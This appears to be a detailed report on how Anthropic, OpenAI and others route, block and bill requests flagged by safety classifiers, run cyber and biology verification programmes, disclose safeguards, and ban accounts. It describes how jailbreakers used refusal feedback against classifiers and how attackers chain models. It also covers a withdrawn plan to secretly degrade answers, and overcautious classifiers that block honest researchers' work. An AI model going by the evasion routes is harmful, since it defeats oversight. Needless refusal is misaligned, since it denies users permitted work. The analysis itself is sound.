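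A weaker model can't fulfill a request for the stronger model's own reasoning. Competitors could use that reasoning to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic therefore blocks prompts that ask Opus to repeat its reasoning word for word, though users can still ask it to explain an answer. For Fable, Anthropic lists distillation among the requests that may fall back to another model, but its developer guide recommends no fallback model for them.

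These routes change often. In June 2026, the only automatic fallback Anthropic supported for developers was from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, whatever the subject. Anthropic later split the route, sending cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept that split, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. By late November, Anthropic also had classifiers on two cheaper models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

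### What happens in the app

A programmer who asks Opus 5.5 to scan her source code for flaws should get an answer from that model. If she then asks for a working exploit to confirm that one of the flaws is real, a classifier may flag the request. If it does, Claude reruns the request on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

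The rest of the conversation stays on Opus 4.8 unless she switches back. If she does, the classifier may flag the conversation again because it still contains her original request. Anthropic suggests editing that message before retrying. She can also turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and she decides whether to reword the request or send it to a weaker model.

When a session stays on the weaker model after a flag, a single mistaken flag can affect many answers. If a classifier wrongly flags the fifth of a programmer's 40 messages and she doesn't switch back, Opus 4.8 writes the last 36 answers, or nine-tenths of the session.

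She may also struggle to find out what caused the flag, since the checks cover everything the model reads. If the cause is a malware report that Claude found on the web, rewording her question may not help. She sees a notice that the model changed, but Anthropic doesn't promise to identify the passage responsible.

### What happens through the API

Fallback works differently for businesses that build products on Claude through its application programming interface (API). Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request produces a response marked as a refusal. The response usually gives one of five categories (cyber harm, biological harm, frontier AI development, extraction of reasoning, or other harms), but the category may be empty. The same marker appears when the model itself declines, so a developer has to check the category to see whether a classifier was responsible.

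A flagged request goes to another model only if the business has set this up. The business can accept Anthropic's recommended model for each category or choose up to three models itself. If it does neither, its customers may see an empty reply. Its engineers may not notice, because the API reports a refusal as a successful request, so ordinary error monitoring will not detect it.

Fallback does not cover every request, even when a business has configured it. When an AI agent's tools make their own calls to Claude, each of those calls needs its own fallback setting. The API's automatic fallback also does not work for batch requests or for Haiku 5.5. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user still gets the refusal.

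After a fallback, the API usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This saves the business from paying for repeated attempts that would probably fail, but it also sends harmless follow-up questions to the weaker model.

### Who pays for a blocked request?

If a classifier blocks a request before the model produces any output, Anthropic charges the customer when the category is biology, frontier AI development or extraction of reasoning, but not when it is cybersecurity or other harms. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and whatever the model has already written. The fallback answer costs extra, though in most cases Anthropic credits the cost of loading the conversation into a second model.

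The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around Anthropic's safeguards, and it applies only in categories where Anthropic measures few false positives. It probably has little effect on attackers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (word fragments). If the same billing rules apply to that model, an attacker could send 100,000 biology prompts of 1,000 tokens each for about $800, which might discourage a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

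Legitimate scientists also pay this charge. At the same price, a vaccine researcher who submitted a 100,000-token document would pay 80 cents for each blocked attempt. Anthropic's narrower definition does not count such blocks as false positives, so the false-positive rate in biology can be low even if many honest researchers pay for answers they never receive.

### Fallback or refusal?

Falling back to a weaker model is usually better for an honest user than a refusal, because the user gets some answer without having to start again. It gives an attacker little that they couldn't already get, as long as the weaker model is sold to the public. If Fable refused a request, the attacker could paste it into Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, which can block the request.

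This argument is weaker when an attacker can combine two models, as Trajectory Labs did in its tests of Fable 5.1. Fallback makes this slightly easier because the weaker model takes over a conversation that already contains the stronger model's output. If a block interrupts a streamed answer, one sent to the user as the model writes it, the weaker model continues from the text already written. An attacker could copy that text to the weaker model by hand, so the extra danger is probably modest, but a refusal would avoid it.

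A weaker answer can also mislead an honest user. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in an Anthropic test. Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off, or about 150 fewer. Opus 4.8 is older and would probably find fewer still. A programmer who received a clean report from a weaker model might release code with flaws that a stronger model would have found, whereas if she had been refused, she would know that her code had not been checked.

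Refusal makes most sense where even weak help would be harmful. Simple ransomware can shut down a small hospital, so sending the request to an older model would be a poor safeguard if that model would write the ransomware. Falling back to an older model suits tasks where the danger comes mainly from the stronger model's extra skill, such as finding flaws that nobody else has noticed.

When OpenAI rerouted requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, users could see the name of the responding model in API logs and in a notice in OpenAI's command-line tool. OpenAI initially applied some checks to whole accounts, and affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the company's trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to move mostly to checks on individual requests, which would let a developer with a flagged request keep using the newer model for unrelated work.

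It is unclear whether Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, still sends flagged requests to an older model and, if so, which one. For GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI has mainly described blocking answers, and its current access programme offers approved users "reduced refusals". Microsoft's human reviewers in Azure can consider context that a classifier missed, but a review could delay a programmer more than a switch to another model would.

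### Judging a cyber request by its content

All these routes depend on a classifier to decide which requests are dangerous. One way to write the rules for that decision is to use the framework Linder and colleagues proposed in February 2026, which rates a request on five properties of its content.

The table applies the framework to two requests. The first is the search described earlier, which looks for password files in a company's cloud storage. Experts rated it on all five properties. The second is a scan of private code for common flaws. Linder and colleagues give its contribution rating and a frequency rating for a very similar request. The ratings marked "probably" are estimates based on their definitions.

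| Property | What it measures | Find and download password files, then wipe the logs | Scan private code for common flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Meaningful | Minimal |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Medium | Probably low or medium, depending on the software |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would supply | Low to moderate | Probably moderate |
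| Defensive benefit | How far the answer would improve security | Limited | Probably significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Low | Quite common |

Linder and colleagues use the first three ratings to estimate how useful an answer would be to an attacker, and the last two, together with complexity, to estimate its value to defenders. Frequency matters because refusing a common request inconveniences many people, while a few skilled attackers cause much of the harm.

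A developer still has to decide how to combine the ratings. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* includes a sample policy, which it calls highly restrictive, that allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The password search fails both tests. The code scan passes if its risk is low but fails if an expert rates the risk as medium, perhaps because the code runs a payment system. The paper acknowledges that such a policy would probably block many useful defensive requests. The more permissive sample policies use all five properties.

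The main advantage of this approach is that an attacker gains nothing by adding "this is an authorised test" to a request. A developer could also explain a refusal by citing particular ratings, and an auditor could check whether similar requests were treated similarly. But the ratings came from human experts, so a working classifier would have to learn to reproduce their judgements.

Even if a developer otherwise judges requests by content alone, it seems sensible to make an exception for stated malicious intent. People rarely claim a criminal purpose falsely, though anyone can invent an innocent one. If a user says she wants to scan a former employer's code to rob the company, the developer has good reason to believe her. Anthropic prohibits requests with stated malicious intent even for its most trusted cyber users.

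The content of a request also doesn't show whether the user owns a program or stole it, so Linder and colleagues suggest giving more permissive access to users who have verified their identity. Anthropic says it is already working "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards, but doesn't list them. Users whose work is still blocked have to apply for trusted access.

### Anthropic's three levels of cyber access

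Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work beyond secure coding, and that the programme now has three levels instead of one. The programme also absorbs Project Glasswing, which let organisations that secure critical software use the Mythos models.

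| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Organisations only | Organisations that test critical systems |
| Work it unlocks | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
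| Main evidence | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Proof of testing experience and authorisation | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

For Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic will tighten both security rules on 15 December 2026, because a stolen key would let an intruder work under the looser safeguards too.

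Red Team Access requires much more. A company's own testing team must prove that the company runs a real security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority approves every test, and supply professional certificates, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic also expects background checks on staff.

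Established testing firms have an easier route because they need only one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A firm without such a credential needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and proof of recent work. Freelance testers, however experienced, can't apply for this level as individuals.

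Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 at different access levels on ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, running each five times. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

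The 46 blocks under Defense Access are not necessarily mistakes, because that level is not meant to cover full attacks. Security at the Red Team level depends heavily on vetting, because an attacker who obtained that access by deception, or took over an approved account, would have met no classifier block in any of these simulations. Some real-time blocks remain at the Red Team level, for example on deploying ransomware.

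Members also give up some privacy. Anthropic normally requires them to let it keep their data to monitor for misuse, and by default a person may review automated flags. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support such review, so only customers with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. A later system should let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Until then, a consultant bound by a strict confidentiality agreement may be unable to join even if she passes every other check.

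Approval covers only an organisation's own code and systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use Claude for clients and can be removed for doing so without it. None of the levels changes the biology safeguards.

Enterprise customers can now use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme if they use it through Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and monitors it for new flaws. Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 through the product in August 2026, as announced in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). These customers can use the model to find flaws, but not for every kind of cyber request.

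The benefits of access could be large. Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of some members, and Anthropic thinks the true number is much higher. The figure does not show how many of these vulnerabilities members would have found with a weaker model.

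### The programme for biologists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.2, for internal research and development. A drug company whose toxicology questions keep falling back to Opus 5 could apply.

The programme is for organisations that do legitimate life-sciences research. Anthropic's help pages do not list levels, required documents or review times for it, as they do for cybersecurity, and they do not describe a procedure for rejected applicants. They also mention no route for individuals, so an independent researcher or a student may have no way to get past the biology classifiers.

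### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, around the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. By June 2026, OpenAI placed fewer restrictions on verified defenders using GPT-5.5 and had a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attacks.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Companies, governments and individuals aged 18 or over can apply. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and research under controlled conditions, and is open only to approved organisations, with a few exceptions for individuals.

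OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its cybersecurity abilities, their planned work and their identity. It also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI publishes nothing as specific as Anthropic's lists of certificates and credentials, so applicants are less able to tell in advance whether they will qualify.

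The newest models are mostly reserved for Red members. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two of the GPT-6 models. It reduces them on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models only for users whose organisation also has Red approval, and it has no effect on the GPT-6.2 models. Red members can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both limit an independent researcher to defensive work. Anthropic lets her use its strongest cyber model, Mythos 5.2, while OpenAI gives her fewer refusals only on its older models. Anthropic's offer looks better for analysing malware. For an authorised penetration test, both companies would normally require her to work through an approved organisation.

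After approval, OpenAI's looser safeguards take effect only once an administrator enables them and, in Codex, the user turns on a switch. Some blocks that approved users complain about may occur because a setting is still off. OpenAI does not allow members to use Daybreak for their own customers.

### Correcting mistakes

A user whose harmless request triggers a classifier has few ways to challenge the decision. Anthropic offers a feedback button and says the feedback helps it narrow its safeguards, but it does not promise to reconsider individual requests or reply. OpenAI's early-2026 guidance for Codex gave users a feedback command for reporting wrongly rerouted requests. Approved Daybreak users can send OpenAI's support team the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task.

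Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and recommends doing so if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence. They keep any lower level of access that Anthropic has approved. OpenAI's guidance for Daybreak does not describe an appeal.

Anthropic has published some of its reasons for turning organisations down. It may reject an organisation whose main business isn't defensive or whose identity it can't confirm. It also considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A company missing a certificate can supply it within a week, but reapplying would do little for one turned down because of the country it operates in, which it can't easily change.

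In July 2026, Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and provided an appeal form, which approved users could also use if a classifier kept blocking legitimate work. By December, the instructions for rejected applicants listed only reapplying. The new programme describes its requirements in much more detail, which should prevent some mistakes, but an applicant who meets them and is still rejected has no stated right to have someone else review the decision.

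## Must the user be told that a request was flagged or rerouted?

None of the main EU or California laws on AI, online services, data protection or consumer rights clearly requires a developer to tell users each time it flags or reroutes a request. Anthropic and OpenAI now usually tell their direct users anyway. Anthropic extended the practice to all of Claude Fable 5's new safeguards only after researchers protested against one that gave users no notice.

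A developer can be open about a safeguard to different degrees. It can disclose publicly that it restricts certain kinds of request, tell a user whenever a restriction affects her request, and tell her which rule or passage was responsible.

Suppose a programmer asks for a security check and her request goes to a weaker model. If she has only read the policy, she can't tell whether a report of no problems came from the model she chose. If she gets a notice, she knows to have the code checked again, and if it includes the reason, she also knows whether to reword her question or remove a file.

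### The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation fell back to Claude Opus 4.8.

The system card also described a fourth safeguard, which the post left out. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train a model across many machines or designing chips for machine learning. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, reproduces the original passage. Anthropic wrote that it would make Fable's own answers less effective rather than fall back to another model, and that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user."

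Anthropic listed three ways of doing this: modifying the user's prompt, using steering vectors (patterns added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning (extra training that changes only a small part of the model). The user would still have received a helpful-looking answer from Fable, with nothing to show that Anthropic had weakened it.

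Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. At that share of traffic, the hypothetical developer with 10 million requests a day would have about 3,000 affected requests a day.

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but a prohibition does little to stop people willing to break it. A spokesperson later added that Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. Competition probably played a part too, since Anthropic still calls the first version "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the revised card.

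*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that protests began within hours. They came from open-source researchers, who often criticise Anthropic, and from safety experts, who often support it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in a post reproduced by WinBuzzer (2026) that hidden degradation could silently damage all sorts of work, including some of his own. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

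In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to impose the visible cyber and biology filters, even though they seemed oversensitive, but he called the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

The research firm SemiAnalysis said Fable was degrading its work on running AI models on graphics chips, according to The Next Web (2026). Outsiders had no good way to check, because a deliberately weakened answer can look like an ordinary poor one.

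Anthropic changed its policy within two days. On 10 June it told journalists that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer explanation that the company's developer account, ClaudeDevs, published afterwards. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, users would see this every time, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal.

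Anthropic updated the system card on 11 June. The next day, it suspended Fable 5 for everyone because of a US export-control order. It restored access on 1 July, so few people saw the visible version in its first weeks.

### What later accounts get wrong

In the first version of the safeguard, Fable would have written weakened answers itself, and Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in the system card. Many press reports instead describe silent rerouting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable would default to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also reported quiet rerouting, and said incorrectly that Anthropic had not disclosed the restriction in the model's documentation. Anyone trying to detect such a safeguard may be able to spot rerouting from logs that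 name the model that responded, but a weakened answer from Fable would still carry Fable's name.

Other accounts confuse the hidden safeguard with the visible ones. WinBuzzer described the hidden one as a measure against distillation, although Anthropic had promised a visible fallback for distillation from the first day. Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) counts an immunologist's use of the word "cancer" among the silent fallbacks, although Anthropic had said it would notify users about biology flags too.

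Noqta also says, crediting Fortune, that the hidden safeguard affected 0.05 per cent of tasks. But Goldman's report in Fortune gives 0.03 per cent, in line with the original system card. The higher figure may be a mistake, an estimate for the visible version, which Anthropic expected to flag harmless requests more often, or a confusion with the 0.05 per cent refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for a different classifier. The revised system card has no estimate that would settle the question, so 0.03 per cent remains the better figure for the hidden version.

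### Why a developer might stay silent

Telling users that a request was flagged gives attackers feedback they can use to change the request and try again, and an automated attack can repeat this many times. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute used this kind of feedback to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. If the only sign of a safeguard is a slightly worse answer, the attacker learns much less from each attempt.

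Anthropic also argued that a hidden safeguard can be narrower, because a developer needs a wider safety margin when people can test where a classifier intervenes. It said that hiding the safeguard had allowed it to release Fable quickly with very few false positives, and warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while the company improved the classifiers.

A reader of the essay commented that they had already encountered one of these fallbacks while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. They said Opus 4.8 did the work so well that they would not have noticed the switch without being told.

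Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gave its real reasons but weighed them badly. He would prefer a visible safeguard even if it triggered ten times as often, because a hidden one makes many more people suspicious than it affects. In the invented example, that would mean 30,000 visible fallbacks a day instead of 3,000 weakened answers. His preference makes sense as long as the fallback model is good, since most of the extra 27,000 users would still get a competent answer.

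*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic, if silence protects better against jailbreaks, did not use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the danger is greater. One possible reason is that a slightly weakened answer may be enough to slow down a rival's long research project but could still give too much help to someone making a weapon. Silence in cybersecurity could also directly harm honest programmers by giving them false confidence in their code.

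It is also unclear how long a determined opponent would take to notice weakened answers if the developer didn't disclose them. Two commenters on the essay disagreed about this, though neither had tested it. One thought Chinese developers would recognise the weakened answers within a few hours. The other doubted this, because people who had never seen Fable's full ability in AI research would have nothing to compare the answers with.

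A developer can tell a user that her request was flagged and still limit what attackers learn. It can name a broad category, as Anthropic's API does, without identifying the passage that caused the flag. An honest user then has to guess which part of her request to change.

### What users lose without notice

Users can't report a false positive they don't know about. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it asked users to send feedback on mistaken flags and directed API customers to an appeal form. If the safeguard had stayed hidden, users would hardly ever have complained about specific requests, however many mistakes it made. Anthropic would have had to find the errors itself, with less pressure to do so.

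Not telling users that a request was flagged or rerouted can also spoil research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how even visible safeguards distort tests of Fable 5. Fable scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and came second. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56 per cent and it dropped to 94th place.

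On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8 and 22.0 per cent overall. These figures imply that about 15 per cent of the tasks fell back. The testers could separate the two results because they knew which model had answered. If Anthropic had silently weakened Fable's answers instead, the testers would have had only the overall figure and might have mistaken it for Fable's real ability.

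The same problem affects people who use Claude to do research rather than to study Claude. An engineer might ask Fable to write code for a new training method, see poor results and abandon the method, when the results were poor because Anthropic had deliberately made the code worse. She could publish the wrong conclusion without suspecting the safeguard.

Notifying users also helps outsiders see how widely a developer applies its rule. "Frontier LLM development" has no clear boundary, and much safety research uses the same methods as research on making models more capable. The essay's author asked friends who do safety research whether their work would trigger the hidden safeguard. Almost none could tell, which made them extremely hesitant to use Fable. The safeguard therefore discouraged people whose work might never have triggered it.

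If Anthropic had later widened the rule, users might have noticed Fable getting worse at some tasks, but they could not have told whether the cause was a new policy or an ordinary fault. By contrast, users could see when a biology question fell back to Opus 4.8, and they quickly posted examples of harmless questions that did. Anthropic had already planned to narrow those safeguards, but the public examples made the change harder to delay.

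The restriction may be unjustified even if users are told about it. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Howard's objection also still applies, because Anthropic's own researchers can use its best models for work in which outsiders get a weaker one.

### Who receives the notice

Anthropic promised notice "every time". In its own apps, it notifies the user. Through the API, it notifies the business that built the product, which decides whether to tell its customers. A lawyer using a research tool built on Claude might therefore get an answer from a weaker model without knowing it, even though Anthropic had notified the tool's developer.

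In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting some GPT-5.3-Codex requests to GPT-5.2 before all its clients could notify users. At first, only an alpha (early test) version of its command-line tool displayed a message, though OpenAI promised to add the message to its other clients within days. In the meantime, a programmer using the ordinary version could have received answers from the older model without seeing a message. OpenAI had disclosed the policy and evidently meant to notify users, whereas Anthropic had designed its hidden safeguard to work without notice.

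In an earlier dispute, OpenAI users objected to rerouting based on emotional distress rather than misuse. In early September 2025, the company announced that it would soon route some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model sometimes answered their emotional messages. Many complained that they had paid for a choice of model and that OpenAI was overriding it without telling them.

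Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on X that OpenAI was testing a system that chose a model for each message. He said that any switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Answering on request is less useful than a notice, because a user has to suspect a switch before asking and would have to ask again after every answer. The argument about attackers is also much weaker here, since few people in distress are trying to defeat a classifier.

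### What the law requires

Most of the relevant laws require some disclosure of policy. Few require notice of each event, and those that do fit chatbots poorly.

| Law | Disclose the policy? | Notify the user of each event? | Give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, in the terms of service, if the Act covers the chatbot | Only for certain restrictions by hosting services | Yes, for the same restrictions |
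| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes, for significant decisions made entirely by software | No express duty | On request, for the same decisions |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | To the AI Office and to businesses that build on the model | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for restrictions that apply generally | No | No |
| EU and US consumer law | Yes, if leaving it out would mislead customers | Possibly, if silence would mislead them | No general duty |

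Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, comes closest to giving users a right to know why they were restricted. It applies when a hosting service restricts a user because her content is illegal or breaks its terms. The service must tell her what it has restricted, the facts and the legal or contractual ground it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how she can challenge the decision.

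It is uncertain whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, which the Act defines as one that stores information provided by a user at the user's request. ChatGPT and Claude store conversations, but their main function is to generate answers. Features that publish users' own material, such as shared conversations or a public store of customised chatbots, are more likely to count. ChatGPT's search feature could also fall under the Act's strictest rules for search engines, which can apply from 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million in 2025. But this would not determine whether Article 17 applies, because that article is about hosting.

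Article 17 also covers only certain restrictions, including removing or hiding a user's content, suspending all or part of the service, and closing an account. Blocking an answer might count as suspending part of the service, but the argument is weaker for a fallback because the user still gets an answer.

A classifier made deliberately broad as a safety margin may flag a vaccine researcher's question. The developer does not claim that she broke the law or its terms, so it may not owe her any reasons. Under this reading, a suspected attacker would have a better claim to an explanation than an honest researcher.

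Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, limits decisions that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, if those decisions have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can usually ask for human review and contest the result, and is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about credit checks, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that companies must explain intelligibly how they actually used a person's data to reach the result. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the company's interests against the person's.

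A single fallback on a coding question is unlikely to be significant enough for Article 22, but losing an account that someone needs for work might be.

The GDPR's right of access could be more useful in ordinary cases. If a developer stores a flag against an identifiable person's account, the flag is personal data, and that person can ask for a copy. The developer normally has a month to reply and can withhold details if disclosing them would harm the rights of others. The user might learn that a classifier had flagged her, but probably long after she had relied on the answer.

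The AI Act's main transparency rule, Article 50, doesn't require providers to tell users that a request fell back to another model. It requires them to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. These duties are the same whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 writes the answer, so a provider can comply without saying which model did.

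Article 53 of the Act, which is more relevant to businesses, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A safeguard that makes some answers worse is arguably a limitation, but a general description of it would probably be enough, without a message for each affected request. The Code of Practice does not require providers to tell users that a request was flagged.

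SB 53 also does not require a developer to tell a particular user that a restriction has affected her. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes any generally applicable restrictions on the model's use. Anthropic may well have met this duty with its original system card, since the card disclosed the hidden safeguard.

Consumer law is less specific but may apply more widely. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about something important to their choices, including by omission. California's Unfair Competition Law is similarly broad. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from hiding information that an average consumer needs to make a purchasing decision. The EU's directive on digital content requires services to match their contract and have the qualities consumers can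 reasonably expect, based partly on the trader's public statements.

Critics of the hidden fourth safeguard could have cited the launch post, in which Anthropic listed the areas its classifiers covered and promised to tell users about every fallback. Both statements were arguably accurate, because this safeguard did not cause a fallback, but a reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic would disclose every intervention. Customers would presumably also have paid Fable's full price, $50 per million output tokens, for answers that Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

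Anthropic could have replied that it had described the safeguard in the system card and that the safeguard affected very few customers. Many of those customers were probably businesses, which EU consumer law generally does not protect. A court might still have asked how many buyers would find one passage in a 319-page document. No regulator is known to have brought a case over the safeguard, and Anthropic's quick reversal makes a case less likely.

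Anthropic's promise that users will see every fallback has changed its legal position. If the company secretly weakened answers to the same kinds of request again, customers could point to a specific public statement that was no longer true, and a false statement is usually easier to prove than a misleading omission.

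## When does a flag lead to a ban or a report to the authorities?

A single flag seldom leads to a ban, and the law rarely requires a developer to report flagged use to the authorities. The main exception is child sexual abuse material, which US law requires companies to report once they know about it. Most other reporting duties begin only after an incident or serious harm, so developers largely decide for themselves whether to warn the police about a dangerous user. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Canada without telling the police, and eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

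### From single flags to a judgement on an account

Suppose a user sends 600 benign requests a month, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of such requests at random. She has roughly a one in 2,500 chance of getting five or more flags in a month, so five flags would be a good reason to look at her account. But among 10 million such users, about 4,000 would reach five flags in a month by chance.

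Five flags would mean very little for a penetration tester. If 2 per cent of her requests trigger the classifier, she'll collect about 12 flags a month from legitimate work. A fixed limit would get specialists banned long before it caught a careful attacker, so a reviewer also has to consider what the requests were about, how they fit together and who sent them.

At OpenAI, a ban and a police report are separate decisions. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described the process in a letter to Canadian ministers about the Tumbler Ridge account. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether to refer her to the police.

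Anthropic may warn users, suspend them or close their accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location. The last need not involve misuse. A ban can also cut off a whole company's access to Claude, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a website for programmers.

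A user banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in with the closed account and filling out a form. The safeguards team can then investigate, but the company sets no deadline for a reply. Individual subscribers can still log in to export their data or delete the account. These rights are limited but clearer than those of someone whose harmless question triggered a classifier, who can usually only send feedback.

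### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated on 23 July, gives figures for bans and appeals in the first half of the year. The January edition gives total bans for the previous six months, and the post on bans quotes the appeal figures for that period.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
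| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3 per cent | 10.6 per cent |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12 per cent | 0.37 per cent |

Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. At that rate, staff probably could not have read the conversations behind each ban. Anthropic does not explain the increase or break down the total by reason, so readers can't tell how many users it banned over cyberattacks or weapons, or how many for living in a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

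The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or heard from more people with good cases. The 42,000 overturned bans are also not a count of all mistaken bans, because only about 3.5 per cent of banned users appealed. If bans were wrong at the same rate among users who didn't appeal, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. The true number is probably much lower, since people who open accounts in bulk for spam have little reason to appeal, but Anthropic would have to check a random sample of bans to find out.

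OpenAI is not known to publish a comparable worldwide count of bans, appeals and reversals.

### Why account reviews need stored conversations

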